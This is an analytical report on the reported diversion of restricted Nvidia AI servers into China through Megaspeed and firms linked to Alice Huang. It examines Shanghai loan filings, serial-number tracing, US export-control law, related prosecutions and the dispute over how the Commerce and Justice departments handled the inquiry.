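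The $270 million total appears to combine the declared value of Century Litong's servers, $200 million, with the amount of the Wuhu loan, $70 million. The loan amount may understate the value of the collateral, which is usually worth more than the loan it secures. China Money Network notes that the values do not necessarily represent new spending or separate purchases. A company can finance the same servers more than once. Reuters describes another deal for 128 servers at up to $450,000 each, or up to $57.6 million in total, which is close to the value of the AVIC transaction. These may be two identical batches or one batch that appears twice. Reuters gives only a maximum price, which is consistent with either.

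A separate inventory at the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 ConnectX-7 network cards and 730 BlueField-3 units, both Nvidia products used to connect servers into a cluster. A Hopper server typically has one ConnectX-7 card for each of its eight AI chips, so 10,000 cards would equip about 1,250 servers, more than twice as many as in the leases. Some of the cards may be spares or belong to servers with Chinese chips. The performance limits on AI chips do not apply to network cards, so having them in Shanghai does not in itself suggest a violation. But they are a sign that someone built, or planned to build, a large cluster there.

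Tencent says it has never owned or operated the project and that others used its name and trademarks without permission. In 2020 Tencent and the local district government announced a strategic partnership to develop the centre, but Tencent could have done so without ever owning or operating it. Tencent says it invested in Century Huatong for its gaming business. Reuters found nothing in the records to show that Tencent bought, rented or operated these servers.

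Century Litong, Century Huatong, AVIC and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters.

### Which chip fits 989 petaflops

One of the leases contains a clue to the model. It describes 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 in all, and gives their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". A petaflop (PFLOP) is a thousand trillion operations a second. Reuters did not name a chip on the basis of this figure, so the inference that follows is not Reuters' own:

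989 PFLOPs ÷ 1,024 chips ≈ 0.97 PFLOPs per chip

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 0.989 PFLOPs for 16-bit operations, which is within 3 per cent of that figure. A likely explanation for the gap is that whoever filled in the form converted the units by dividing by 1,024, as people do with computer memory, instead of by 1,000. The combined rating of 1,024 H100s is about 1,013 PFLOPs, which that mistake would turn into 989. Or the person may have copied the 989 from the data sheet for a single chip and written the wrong unit. Either way, the number points to the same family of chips.

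Other Nvidia products do not fit. The same number of H20s would total about 150 PFLOPs, older A800s about 320, and Blackwell B200s roughly 2,300.

But the H800 and the H200 have the same computing speed as the H100, so the filing suggests a class of chip without showing which of the three it is.

Whether the servers could have been legal depends on which chips they contained. Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence until 23 October 2023. Century Litong started business that year, so it could have bought H800 servers lawfully over the summer and then raised money on them through a sale and leaseback in 2024. The leaseback should not have needed a US licence, because Century Litong would have kept using the machines. If the servers contained H100s or H200s, there was no realistic lawful way to get them into China by the end of 2024.

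Some evidence suggests that H800s circulated among companies close to Huang. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore, bought Dell servers with H800 chips. Chinese government filings later linked the servers to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, a company Huang founded, according to Agence France-Presse. Bloomberg could not establish how Longteng got the servers or whether Huang was involved.

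Aperia's servers may not be an innocent example, since they needed a licence if they left Singapore for China after the October 2023 cut-off. But they needed none if they left before it, so a Hopper server in a Shanghai filing should not automatically count as contraband. Even when reporters know the model, that alone may not be enough to tell whether the export was legal.

The valuation of up to $450,000 a server does not distinguish between the candidates either. It could include a smuggler's mark-up, but it could equally reflect the scarcity of H800s after Nvidia had to stop selling them.

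### Nearly 400 servers identified by serial number

On 2 December 2026 The New York Times went further than Reuters had been able to, reporting that it had identified nearly 400 servers with restricted Nvidia chips at three companies connected to Huang and her family (*Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026, carried by The Straits Times). Its reporters reviewed hundreds of pages of central bank filings and compared the serial numbers with records on the websites of the manufacturers, Gigabyte and the American company Super Micro.

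Most of the servers contain Hopper chips (H100 or H200), and 28 contain Blackwell chips. The companies are in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province. The Hopper servers went to two data centre operators, Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng and Wuhu Century Longteng. Kang Wei, apparently Huang's husband, chaired Wuhu Century Longteng until 2024.

The filings refer only to "AI high-performance servers" or "modules", so a search for Nvidia's name would have found nothing. The serial numbers made it possible to identify the hardware. They can also resolve the ambiguity in the 989-petaflop lease, because a manufacturer's record can distinguish an H100 from an H800.

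The method has limits because a manufacturer's record shows only how a server left the factory, and someone may have changed the chips since. Some server models also come with either H100s or H200s, so a record that gives only the model might not show which chips a server has. It would help if The New York Times published the serial numbers, or if the manufacturers confirmed the matches, as Gigabyte did for the rack in Shanghai. Gigabyte has asked for the records and says it is looking into the matter. Super Micro says it did not do business with the companies linked to Huang. That is compatible with the finding, because servers often pass through several distributors.

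The legal position is fairly clear for the H100s and the Blackwell chips. According to The New York Times, the H200 is the only one of the two Hopper chips that exporters can legally send. The January 2026 policy also allows case-by-case review for the H100, but no report has mentioned an approval. Many of the filings predate Donald Trump's December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales, so the H200s in them can't have come from the licensed shipments that followed, though those in later filings might have.

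Reuters and The New York Times used the same registry and may have found some of the same machines. Wuhu Century Longteng appears in both reports, so some of the 252 modules at Ping An Bank may be among the nearly 400 servers, and adding the two totals would probably count them twice. If the machines overlap, The New York Times has supplied the chip model that Reuters lacked, but the two reports don't independently confirm that the hardware exists, because both rely on what the lenders wrote.

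At eight chips each, 400 servers would hold 3,200 chips, a little over 1 per cent of the 240,000 that The Information says a network of companies moved into China. The filings cannot confirm or refute the larger total. A company that pays cash has no lender to register a claim, and The New York Times was looking at companies with ties to one family.

The new finding also does not show that the servers passed through Megaspeed. Huang's family connects her to the recipients, and Megaspeed's imports show that she had access to the same kinds of chips. These links justify checking Megaspeed's delivery lists for these serial numbers. A match would be the most direct evidence yet that Megaspeed was part of the route. If the numbers appeared on another buyer's list instead, there would be an explanation for this hardware that did not involve Megaspeed.

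### Purchases by blacklisted universities

Chinese universities and other public bodies also leave procurement records, because they generally have to advertise large purchases and publish the results. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*, published on 19 November 2026, that universities on the US blacklist had obtained Nvidia hardware.

Reuters had reported earlier cases. In January 2024 it found that the Harbin Institute of Technology, which Washington had blacklisted in 2020, bought six Nvidia A100 chips in May 2023 to train an AI model. Exporting the A100 to China had required a licence since 2022. In April 2024, according to AsiaOne, Reuters reported that Chinese entities had obtained restricted chips in Gigabyte, Dell and Super Micro servers through local resellers after the US tightened its rules in November 2023. Reuters could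 not establish whether the resellers had bought the servers before the change.

A procurement record often names the chip and the buyer, which many loan filings do not. It rarely gives a serial number, so it is much less useful for tracing how the chips reached the buyer. Its value also depends on the stage of the purchase. A tender notice shows what the buyer wanted. An award notice shows who won the contract and at what price, but the winner may not deliver, or may supply something else. Only a delivery or acceptance record comes close to proving that the chips arrived.

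The chip model matters less legally when the buyer is blacklisted, because suppliers usually need a licence even for products that an ordinary Chinese company could buy freely. In the summer of 2023, a reseller could lawfully have sold new H800s to a Chinese internet company but not to a blacklisted university. The rules also cover transfers inside China, so a local reseller with old stock would have needed permission too.

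The university purchases suggest that restricted hardware reaches Chinese buyers through ordinary domestic dealers as well as through large data-centre companies. Six chips fit in a single server, and some dealers probably had stock from before the controls. Such sales are much harder to monitor than a $14 million loan, and finding chips at a university does not by itself show a link to Megaspeed.

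### What each record proves

The table treats each finding separately. "Unknown" for the route means nobody has publicly traced the hardware through Megaspeed or any other importer into China.

| Finding | Model | Place | Date of entry | Route | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuoyao's rack, from Bloomberg | GB300 NVL72, from a serial number that Gigabyte confirms | Yangtze River Delta Project, according to the filing | Between late 2025 and November 2026 | Gigabyte to a Malaysian customer, then unknown | Unlawful unless there was an unreported licence for China |
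| Kezhan's Blackwell server, from Bloomberg | GB200, from Kezhan's description | Yangtze River Delta Project, according to the filing | Probably by late 2025 | Unknown | Unlawful unless there was an unreported licence |
| Kezhan's 32 Hopper servers, from Bloomberg | H200, from Kezhan's description | Probably the same site | Probably by late 2025 | Unknown | Probably unlawful, as licensed deliveries began in August 2026 |
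| Century Litong's leases of up to 512 servers, from Reuters | H100, H800 or H200 for one batch of 128, by calculation; otherwise unknown | Yangtze River Delta complex in four of five leases | Unknown; financed between May and December 2024 | Unknown | Open, as H800s could have arrived lawfully before 23 October 2023 |
| Network equipment, from Reuters | ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3, named in the inventory | Yangtze River Delta complex | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of a violation from the model alone |
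| Wuhu Century Longteng's 252 modules, from Reuters | Not given; the loan suggests eight-chip servers | Not given | Unknown; pledged in April 2026 | Unknown | Open |
| Nearly 400 servers, from The New York Times | H100, H200 and 28 with Blackwell chips, from serial numbers | Companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui | Unknown; many filings predate December 2025 | Super Micro or Gigabyte, then unknown | No known lawful route for the H100 and Blackwell chips; depends on the date for the H200s |
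| Aperia's Dell servers, from Bloomberg | H800, from a person familiar with the purchase | Linked in filings to Shanghai Longteng | Unknown | Dell servers bought by Aperia, then unknown | Depends on whether they arrived before 23 October 2023 |
| University purchases, from Yang | Nvidia chips | Blacklisted Chinese universities | Not established by a purchase record alone | Not established by a purchase record alone | Licence usually needed if the university was already on the Entity List |

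## Tracing servers through assemblers and resellers

Investigators can use a serial number in a Shanghai loan filing to trace a server to the factory that built it, but not to identify the companies that handled it in between. Such equipment often changes hands several times, as Stan notes from Bloomberg's reporting, and sellers often ship smuggled hardware first to a country without restrictions. To reconstruct the route, investigators need records from each company. They can compel Nvidia to produce its records, but can rarely compel the company that sent the server to China.

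### From Nvidia to the data centre

TSMC makes the processors in Taiwan, and Nvidia's contractors mount them on boards, typically eight to a board in the Hopper generation. Nvidia supplies the boards to a server assembler such as Gigabyte, Dell, Super Micro or Aivres, which adds ordinary processors, memory, power supplies and a case. The assembler sells the finished server to a distributor or straight to the buyer, who installs it in its own data centre or in rented space.

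Each chip and each server has its own serial number. Nvidia knows which assembler received a chip, but normally only the assembler knows which server it went into and who bought that server. Tracing one chip therefore requires matching records from two companies, or three if a distributor was involved.

| Transfer | Who holds the records | Who has to check | US power to get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
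| Nvidia to assembler | Both companies; Nvidia has the chips' serial numbers | Nvidia | Strong, because Nvidia is American |
| Assembler to distributor | The assembler, which has the servers' serial numbers | The assembler | Strong over Dell, Super Micro and Aivres; less direct over Gigabyte |
| Distributor to buyer | The distributor, which has invoices and delivery papers | The distributor | Weak if it has no American business |
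| Buyer to data centre | The buyer and its landlord, which have delivery, access and power records | The buyer, and the landlord if it sees signs of a violation | Depends on the host government |
| Onward to China | The sender, the freight company and customs offices | Whoever sends or carries the server | Very little once the server arrives |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can subpoena companies in the United States, and prosecutors can do so through a grand jury. BIS also requires anyone who exports from the United States to document the export, and companies must keep those records for five years. The records of Megaspeed's first large shipments, in June 2024, should therefore survive until at least June 2029.

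A distributor in Kuala Lumpur is harder for US officials to reach because they normally have to ask the Malaysian government for help. That can take months, and many governments help only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. BIS can put more pressure on a foreign company by threatening to cut it off from American technology. That threat should work on Gigabyte, which cannot build these servers without Nvidia's chips, but not on a shell company whose owners can abandon it after one deal.

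In some cases the US government received no export declaration for the goods. A company that ships a server from California files an electronic declaration of its value, classification and recipient, but a company that ships the same server from Taiwan to Malaysia files nothing with the US government, even though the EAR apply to the shipment. Investigators then depend on the assembler's books or on customs data from Taiwan and Malaysia.

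Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, so a company that sends them to China without one may break Malaysian law as well as American law. Malaysian officers can search premises and seize goods, which BIS agents cannot do there. Agence France-Presse, cited by EconoTimes, reported in November 2026 that Malaysia was investigating a Megaspeed subsidiary over possible diversion. However, Megaspeed's first year of large imports came before the permit requirement.

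### What a seller has to know

BIS can fine an exporter even for an honest mistake, so knowledge matters most for companies further up or down the supply chain that did not make the unlawful shipment.

The EAR define knowledge to include certainty, near-certainty and awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. The "high probability" standard has been in the rules since 1996, and according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, American anti-bribery law applies an identical concept to companies that pay bribes through agents. Without this standard, a company in either setting could avoid liability by letting a middleman do the illegal part and asking no questions.

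The same definition governs the phrase "reason to know", which the regulations also use. A seller who noticed the warning signs and deliberately ignored them therefore has knowledge in this sense, but one who honestly never noticed them does not, even if the seller was careless. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not", but it did not adopt the change.

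Suppose a compliance officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a buyer will send its servers to China. Under the 2004 proposal, the seller would have had knowledge. Under the present wording, it is unclear whether the seller does, because no rule defines what counts as a high probability. At 90 per cent, it would be hard to argue that the seller lacked knowledge.

Bureau of Industry and Security rules forbid a company with this knowledge from buying, selling, storing, transporting, financing or servicing the goods, among other things. The bureau's *Activities involving items that may have been illegally exported or reexported* confirms, in a related provision on Libya, that the ban also covers companies outside the United States. If Shanghai Innovation Bank knew that the Blackwell rack it accepted as collateral had reached China unlawfully, its loan broke American law. There is no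 public evidence that it knew, and Washington would struggle to punish a local Chinese bank anyway. The ban has more practical force for Gigabyte, because repairing a rack it knew was smuggled would itself be a violation.

Companies generally do not have to report violations they discover. A person who learns of a violation "may" notify BIS, according to CustomsMobile's *Reporting of violations*, which reproduces the regulation. An assembler that discovers its server in Shanghai can therefore stop dealing with the customer without telling BIS, though a company that discloses its own violation can usually expect a lighter penalty.

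Buyers who lie are also liable. The statute behind the EAR, reproduced in vLex's *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties* (2023), makes it unlawful to "cause" a violation or to conspire in one. If a buyer hides its Chinese parent and the exporter is fooled into shipping without a licence, prosecutors can still pursue the buyer.

It is less clear when a company as a whole knows something. Export Law Blog noted that the definition of knowledge leaves open whether every employee's knowledge counts as the company's, in discussing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) case against Amplifier Research, an American manufacturer. BIS guidance says that an employee's knowledge can count but doesn't say when. If a salesman hears that a customer's servers are going to Shanghai, the company may therefore be treated as knowing it, even if its compliance department was never told. BIS also warns companies not to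 "self-blind" by cutting off information that reaches them in the ordinary course of business.

BIS has also inferred knowledge from a warning sent by another company, in a case against a company called Unisol. GW Thompson Law questioned whether that was fair, since BIS had not addressed whether anyone at Unisol had read the warning.

### Were the sellers' own sales lawful?

Nvidia's defence rests partly on the lack of a formal government warning about Megaspeed. In *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), a spokesperson points out that Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter when Nvidia blocked it in June 2025. BIS uses such letters to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer.

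This fairly answers the charge that Nvidia ignored an official ban, because there was none. But Nvidia could have acquired knowledge in other ways, and the licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers applied without any letter. When Commerce requested Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, Nvidia learned that investigators had suspicions, though the request did not establish that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Sales after that request would be much harder to defend than sales in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month.

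In a prepared statement to Congress on 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed" was diverting them or would do so. The legal test is broader because it also covers awareness of a high probability of diversion, which a company can have without quite believing that diversion is happening or will happen. His statement could therefore be true and Nvidia could still be liable if its files show that staff had seen serious warning signs and carried on.

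Nvidia can also argue that Aivres, the Californian assembler, was the exporter of most of Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia delivered the boards to Aivres in the United States, the sale was domestic and largely outside the export rules. The US government had put Aivres's reported parent group, Inspur, on the Entity List in March 2023, but listing a Chinese parent did not automatically cover a separate American subsidiary. So Nvidia's sale to Aivres was probably lawful unless Nvidia knew that the servers would be involved in an export violation.

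The defence is weaker on what Nvidia could have known about Megaspeed. Nvidia had approved the company as a partner, and Nvidia's chief executive knew its founder personally.

Megaspeed still imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia blocked it in June 2025, according to Stanciuc. Some may already have been in transit, or held by assemblers and distributors that had paid for them. But in November 2026 Nvidia reportedly told its assemblers to stop shipping to four countries, and they told their customers that the orders would not go out. If Nvidia had the same influence over assemblers in 2025, investigators will want to know whether it tried to stop deliveries to this one customer.

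The assemblers also say they followed the rules. Gigabyte says it had an export licence for the rack it sent to Malaysia, although in late 2025 a shipment to an ordinary Malaysian buyer did not need an American licence. Gigabyte may mean a Taiwanese permit, or an American licence required because of who the customer was. If the licence was American, BIS already has the customer's name in its files. Either way, a lawful first sale does not show what Gigabyte asked about the buyer's plans for a "sample" worth more than $3 million.

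Super Micro denies dealing with the Chinese companies linked to Alice Huang. That would be a sound defence if an independent distributor sold them the servers without Super Micro's knowledge. Constantin (2026) reports in *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* that Megaspeed denies breaking the export rules at all.

### Smuggling cases that reached court

The Department of Justice says that under the Trump administration it has charged seventeen defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors. Most of that value comes from one case.

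In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to send servers to China. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro since 2024. According to the indictment, the group diverted at least $510 million of them to China over a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Prosecutors say the men used false documents and showed auditors non-working replicas in place of the missing machines. The indictment did not charge Super Micro.

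Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, was smaller but had already produced a conviction. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October. Prosecutors said Hsu and the company exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips under false shipping papers between October 2024 and May 2025, and that more than $50 million of the funding came from China. The department also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong over purchases supposedly meant for customers in the United States and in places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Investigators seized more than $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash.

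A third case, in Florida, shows how small an operation can be. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people over 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, which they said had gone to China by way of Malaysia. Agents stopped two later shipments. The defendants allegedly bought through a company registered as a property business, so the order clearly did not fit the buyer's line of work.

Prosecutors have said little about what first alerted them in these cases, but they have described their evidence. They followed payments from China to the American buyers, compared shipping papers with the goods in the boxes, and used messages to show what the defendants knew. In all three cases, some of the accused were in the United States, where agents could arrest them. Alice Huang's whereabouts are unknown, and no published messages show anyone at Megaspeed discussing sending servers to China.

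The Super Micro case is the closest parallel to Megaspeed. It also involves a South-East Asian buyer with billions of dollars of orders, and those sales would have looked much like lawful ones on the assembler's books. Prosecutors described in detail $510 million of diversion, about a fifth of the buyer's purchases. They have published no such breakdown for Megaspeed.

The alleged replicas are also a good reason for inspectors to read serial numbers from running machines. Nvidia has not said whether it read them this way when it "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips.

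### Are Blackwell racks too big to smuggle?

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He said a Grace Blackwell system weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack. Eighteen months later, the Shanghai loan filing listed a Grace Blackwell rack.

A rack weighs a little over 1,500 kilograms, about as much as a family car, and freight companies move cars every day. Cost is no obstacle either, because flying a rack at $10 a kilogram would cost about $15,000, less than half a per cent of the $3.2 million that Megaspeed's subsidiary recorded for one. Smuggling on this scale looks like ordinary cargo with false paperwork.

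Blackwell chips come in individual servers as well as racks. Assemblers build servers with eight B200 chips, and Nvidia's own version weighs about 140 kilograms. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the Financial Times had reported by July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips, including B200s, had been smuggled into China since May.

Nvidia's better argument was that smuggled chips are hard to use after delivery. It told CNBC that month that building data centres with them was a "losing proposition", technically and financially. A full rack needs liquid cooling, more than 100 kilowatts of power and engineers who know the system, and a smuggler's customer cannot get support from Nvidia. These obstacles should put off some buyers, but Chinese cloud companies have capable engineers. A Shanghai bank was willing to accept such a rack as collateral, although the filing does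 not show that anyone had it running.

A rack's size makes it easier to trace, because somebody has to book heavy freight for it and only some data centres can power and cool it. Jensen Huang's claim would have been easier to defend if he had said that racks were hard to hide from an investigator looking for them.

### The reported link to Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese technology company that the US blacklisted in 2019, makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. The allegation that it was involved with Alice Huang's companies rests on much less evidence than the findings about servers in Shanghai.

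TransMedia's *Huawei está detrás del caso Alice Huang, MegaSpeed y NVIDIA?* (2026), an article on a Chilean technology site, summarizes a CNBC investigation of 12 November 2026. CNBC used corporate documents gathered by Tesari, an American business intelligence firm. The documents show a chain of shareholdings from Alice Huang to a data centre whose main customer was Huawei Cloud.

If that is right, Huawei was a customer of a business in which she had an indirect interest. That would not show that Huawei received Nvidia chips from her. A customer may rent only floor space and power and bring its own servers, and Huawei makes servers. A chain of shareholdings can also leave the person at the end with a small stake and no say in the business.

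TransMedia goes further in places, calling the finding one of the most important of the affair. But it treats Huawei's access to Nvidia technology through intermediaries as only a possibility, and finds too little public evidence to claim that Huawei organized spying to copy Nvidia's chips. Megaspeed's biggest known customer was an Alibaba subsidiary, not Huawei.

The question still matters because Huawei, like the blacklisted universities, could not lawfully have received even an H800 without a licence. An investigator would start with the data centre's contract with Huawei Cloud and a dated list of the servers there.

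### Nvidia's halt to South-East Asian shipments

A week after the new licence requirement took effect, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would not let their orders ship, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). It was unclear whether the halt would end once Nvidia and its partners had worked through the new requirements. None of the three companies immediately commented.

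The reports mention no exception for American-owned operators, so the halt as described goes beyond the law. The reports also do not mention Brazil, which the rule covers too. A pause makes sense for Nvidia while it works out which customers qualify, especially with investigators already examining its sales, but much of the burden falls on buyers.

Nobody has published a figure for that cost, but a rough example shows the scale. Suppose an operator in Malaysia has built a hall for 10,000 chips and expects to rent them out at $2 an hour each for 70 per cent of the time. Every month without the servers costs it about $10 million in revenue. It does not have to pay for servers that never arrive, but it may still owe rent, interest and charges for the power it has reserved. A local operator with one building also cannot move the work to another region, the way a large American cloud company can.

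Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* mentions a 90-day period for obtaining licences. This period helps operators that already serve Chinese customers, but not a hospital group or a bank in Jakarta waiting for its first delivery.

The halt should make it harder to order servers for a South-East Asian address and then send them on to China. But distributors in the region still have servers in stock, and scarcity will make those more valuable to smugglers. The reported halt also does not cover Vietnam or India, and C4ADS traced routes through both.

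## Investigating Megaspeed and deciding to blacklist it

Nvidia can refuse to supply a customer, but only the US government can prosecute that customer or put it on the trade blacklist. Federal investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for about two years when the government blacklisted it in November 2026, and the criminal investigation was still open.

### How a prosecution differs from a blacklisting

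To convict Megaspeed, the Justice Department would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company wilfully took part in sending particular chips to a prohibited destination. In export cases, "wilfully" roughly means that the company knew it was breaking the law, even if it didn't know which regulation. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison, and each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

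The Entity List is meant to prevent future violations. The regulation behind it, eCFR's *Part 744—Control Policy*, allows officials to list a company for, among other things, conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, if they are worried enough to want to review the company's purchases in advance. BIS can therefore list a company even if it cannot prove that the company diverted any chips.

| | Criminal prosecution | Entity List entry |
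|---|---|---|
| Aim | Punish past violations | Prevent future ones |
| What officials need | Proof beyond reasonable doubt of a wilful violation | Reasonable cause for concern, based on specific facts |
| Who decides | A grand jury on the charges, a trial jury on guilt | A committee of four or five government departments |
| Speed | Often a year or more before charges | A vote normally due within 30 days of a proposal |
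| Secrecy | Grand jury evidence is secret, and a court can seal the charges | The votes are secret, but the names and the stated ground are public |
| Result | Prison for individuals, fines | A licence requirement, usually with refusal expected |
| How to contest it | Trial and appeal | A written request, which the committee must grant unanimously |

A listing is also much easier to carry out against a foreign company, because BIS can list a company without arresting anyone. Most of Megaspeed's directors reportedly lived in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, and Alice Huang's whereabouts are unknown. Singapore does extradite suspects to the United States, but generally only for conduct that is also a crime in Singapore, and re-exporting a server that only the United States restricts usually isn't.

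No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce and Justice departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred". Unannounced charges could exist, because a court can seal an indictment until the police make an arrest.

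Civil fines need no proof of wilfulness and can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company proven to have diverted $500 million of chips could be fined up to $1 billion. In the joint statement, the Departments of Justice and Commerce claim an eighteen-fold increase in export control penalties compared with the Biden administration. They give no totals, and one or two large settlements could account for much of the increase. Neither department has announced a fine against Megaspeed.

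### The inquiry from 2024 to 2026

The joint statement dates the inquiry to 2024 and the request for Nvidia's sales records to May 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, has since told lawmakers that US authorities had already sought records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026).

That is awkward for Nvidia, which stopped selling to Megaspeed within about a month of the May request. If officials first showed interest in late 2024, Nvidia kept supplying Megaspeed for roughly half a year afterwards. How much this matters depends on what Nvidia could learn from the earlier request. Agencies often ask suppliers about customers without saying why, and Nvidia would have learned far less from a narrow question about one shipment than from the broad demand for sales records that followed. But a government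 request about a new customer with very large orders was at least a reason to look at that customer again.

Nvidia's "no sell" decision and the on-site check both came in June 2025. The joint statement gives no exact date for the decision, so it is unclear whether Nvidia acted before the check or after the police impounded Alice Huang's passport.

In the autumn of 2025, Nvidia officials were still telling The New York Times that Megaspeed had raised no red flags, even though Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. That decision was not an admission that Nvidia's chips had gone to China, since a supplier does not need proof to drop a customer. The officials could also argue that a records request justifies caution without counting as a red flag, but an outsider would have wanted to know that the sales had stopped.

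Jensen Huang and Teter have given conflicting accounts of the decision. Teter said under oath on 2 December 2026 that he had told Jensen Huang "right away" and that Huang "accepted it". A day earlier, Jensen Huang had told the leaders of the same two House committees that he learned of the block "quite a bit later", according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026). He may have forgotten a short conversation, but that seems less likely because Megaspeed had been a very large customer and he knew its founder personally.

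Both men have an interest in how responsibility is assigned. Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had named Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, as reported in *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026). Teter's account moves some of that responsibility back to Huang. An email or calendar entry from June 2025 would be better evidence than either man's memory.

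After the on-site check, the Justice Department took the lead. It has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to the same article by Stanciuc. A witness is neither a "target", whom prosecutors expect to charge, nor a "subject", whose conduct they are examining. Nvidia's status could change as evidence comes in, but for now it is consistent with the joint statement, in which the two departments promise to pursue Megaspeed and don't accuse Nvidia of anything.

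It also shows that the investigation is active, despite Nvidia's claim that the diversion allegations were debunked in 2025.

### The dispute over Nvidia's influence

On 9 November 2026 The New York Times reported that Commerce's investigators had been "deep into a monthslong investigation" of Megaspeed when their work came to "a sudden halt". Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes the passage. The headline refers to Teter's intervention.

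Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) sets out the reported events and separates the allegations from the official record. An unnamed Commerce official said that Teter emailed BIS staff in August 2025 to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The staff declined to meet him and forwarded the emails. Within hours, Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book".

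If that was all Kessler did, it is hard to see as improper. A company's lawyer may ask an agency about a case that involves the company, the agency may refuse to discuss it, and Kessler did not tell his staff to go easy on anyone. The emails would still have been uncomfortable for the investigators, because a lawyer for the company whose records they needed was telling them that their boss had approved the approach.

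Investigators were also told to clear any contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026). Commerce has not said who gave the instruction. An official who had just learned that a lawyer was approaching his staff might reasonably want to protect the inquiry by routing all communication through one channel. But the instruction also gave Kessler, a political appointee, control over when investigators could question the supplier that knew most about Megaspeed's purchases. It would help to know how often they asked permission and whether he ever refused.

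Commerce paused its work later in 2025, and unnamed sources said it did so at the Justice Department's request. Prosecutors often make such requests. If Commerce staff keep interviewing the same people, they may reveal what prosecutors are looking for, and they create more statements that a defence lawyer can challenge. Courts can also object if the government uses an administrative inquiry to secretly collect evidence for a criminal one.

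*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), like several other accounts, mentions the halt and the lawyer's approach together, but the order of events is weak evidence that the approach caused the halt. It would be most useful to know when the Justice Department asked Commerce to stop. If it asked in July 2025, Teter's August emails cannot have been the reason. If it asked in September or later, someone would need to explain what prompted the request and whether Kessler or anyone above him had a part in it.

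Even a request in September could have been routine. The case also went to prosecutors, who can do Nvidia more harm than BIS can, which makes it less likely that Nvidia got the inquiry stopped. Nvidia might still have welcomed a long pause, and nobody outside the government knows how hard the Justice Department worked on the case in its first year. Singapore complained that the department and the FBI gave it little help from September 2025 onwards, which suggests that the case was not moving quickly, though prosecutors may simply have been unwilling to share evidence.

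The Commerce Department responds that it has been "aggressively enforcing its rules" and has followed proper procedure. Donald Trump said on 9 November that the FBI was "looking into" a related matter involving Jensen Huang, and that he had not heard that Huang had "done anything wrong". When a president comments on an open case, it is harder for investigators to show later that they decided it on the evidence.

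### What the joint statement left out

The Justice and Commerce departments issued their statement on 17 November, eight days after The New York Times's report, to "address inaccurate information circulating in public reporting". They did not identify any inaccurate report.

They did answer the broadest version of the allegation, that officials had dropped the matter. The statement confirms that Commerce opened an investigation, asked for records and visited Megaspeed, and that the Justice Department continued a criminal investigation. As an official account with names attached, it deserves more weight than an anonymous claim that the inquiry was dropped.

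But most of the newspaper's story was about how the case changed hands, which the statement barely covers. It says the Justice Department took the lead "following" the June 2025 check, but not how long after. The two departments do not mention Teter's emails, the late-2024 records request he described, the instruction to go through Kessler or any pause in Commerce's work, and they neither confirm nor deny that prosecutors asked for a pause.

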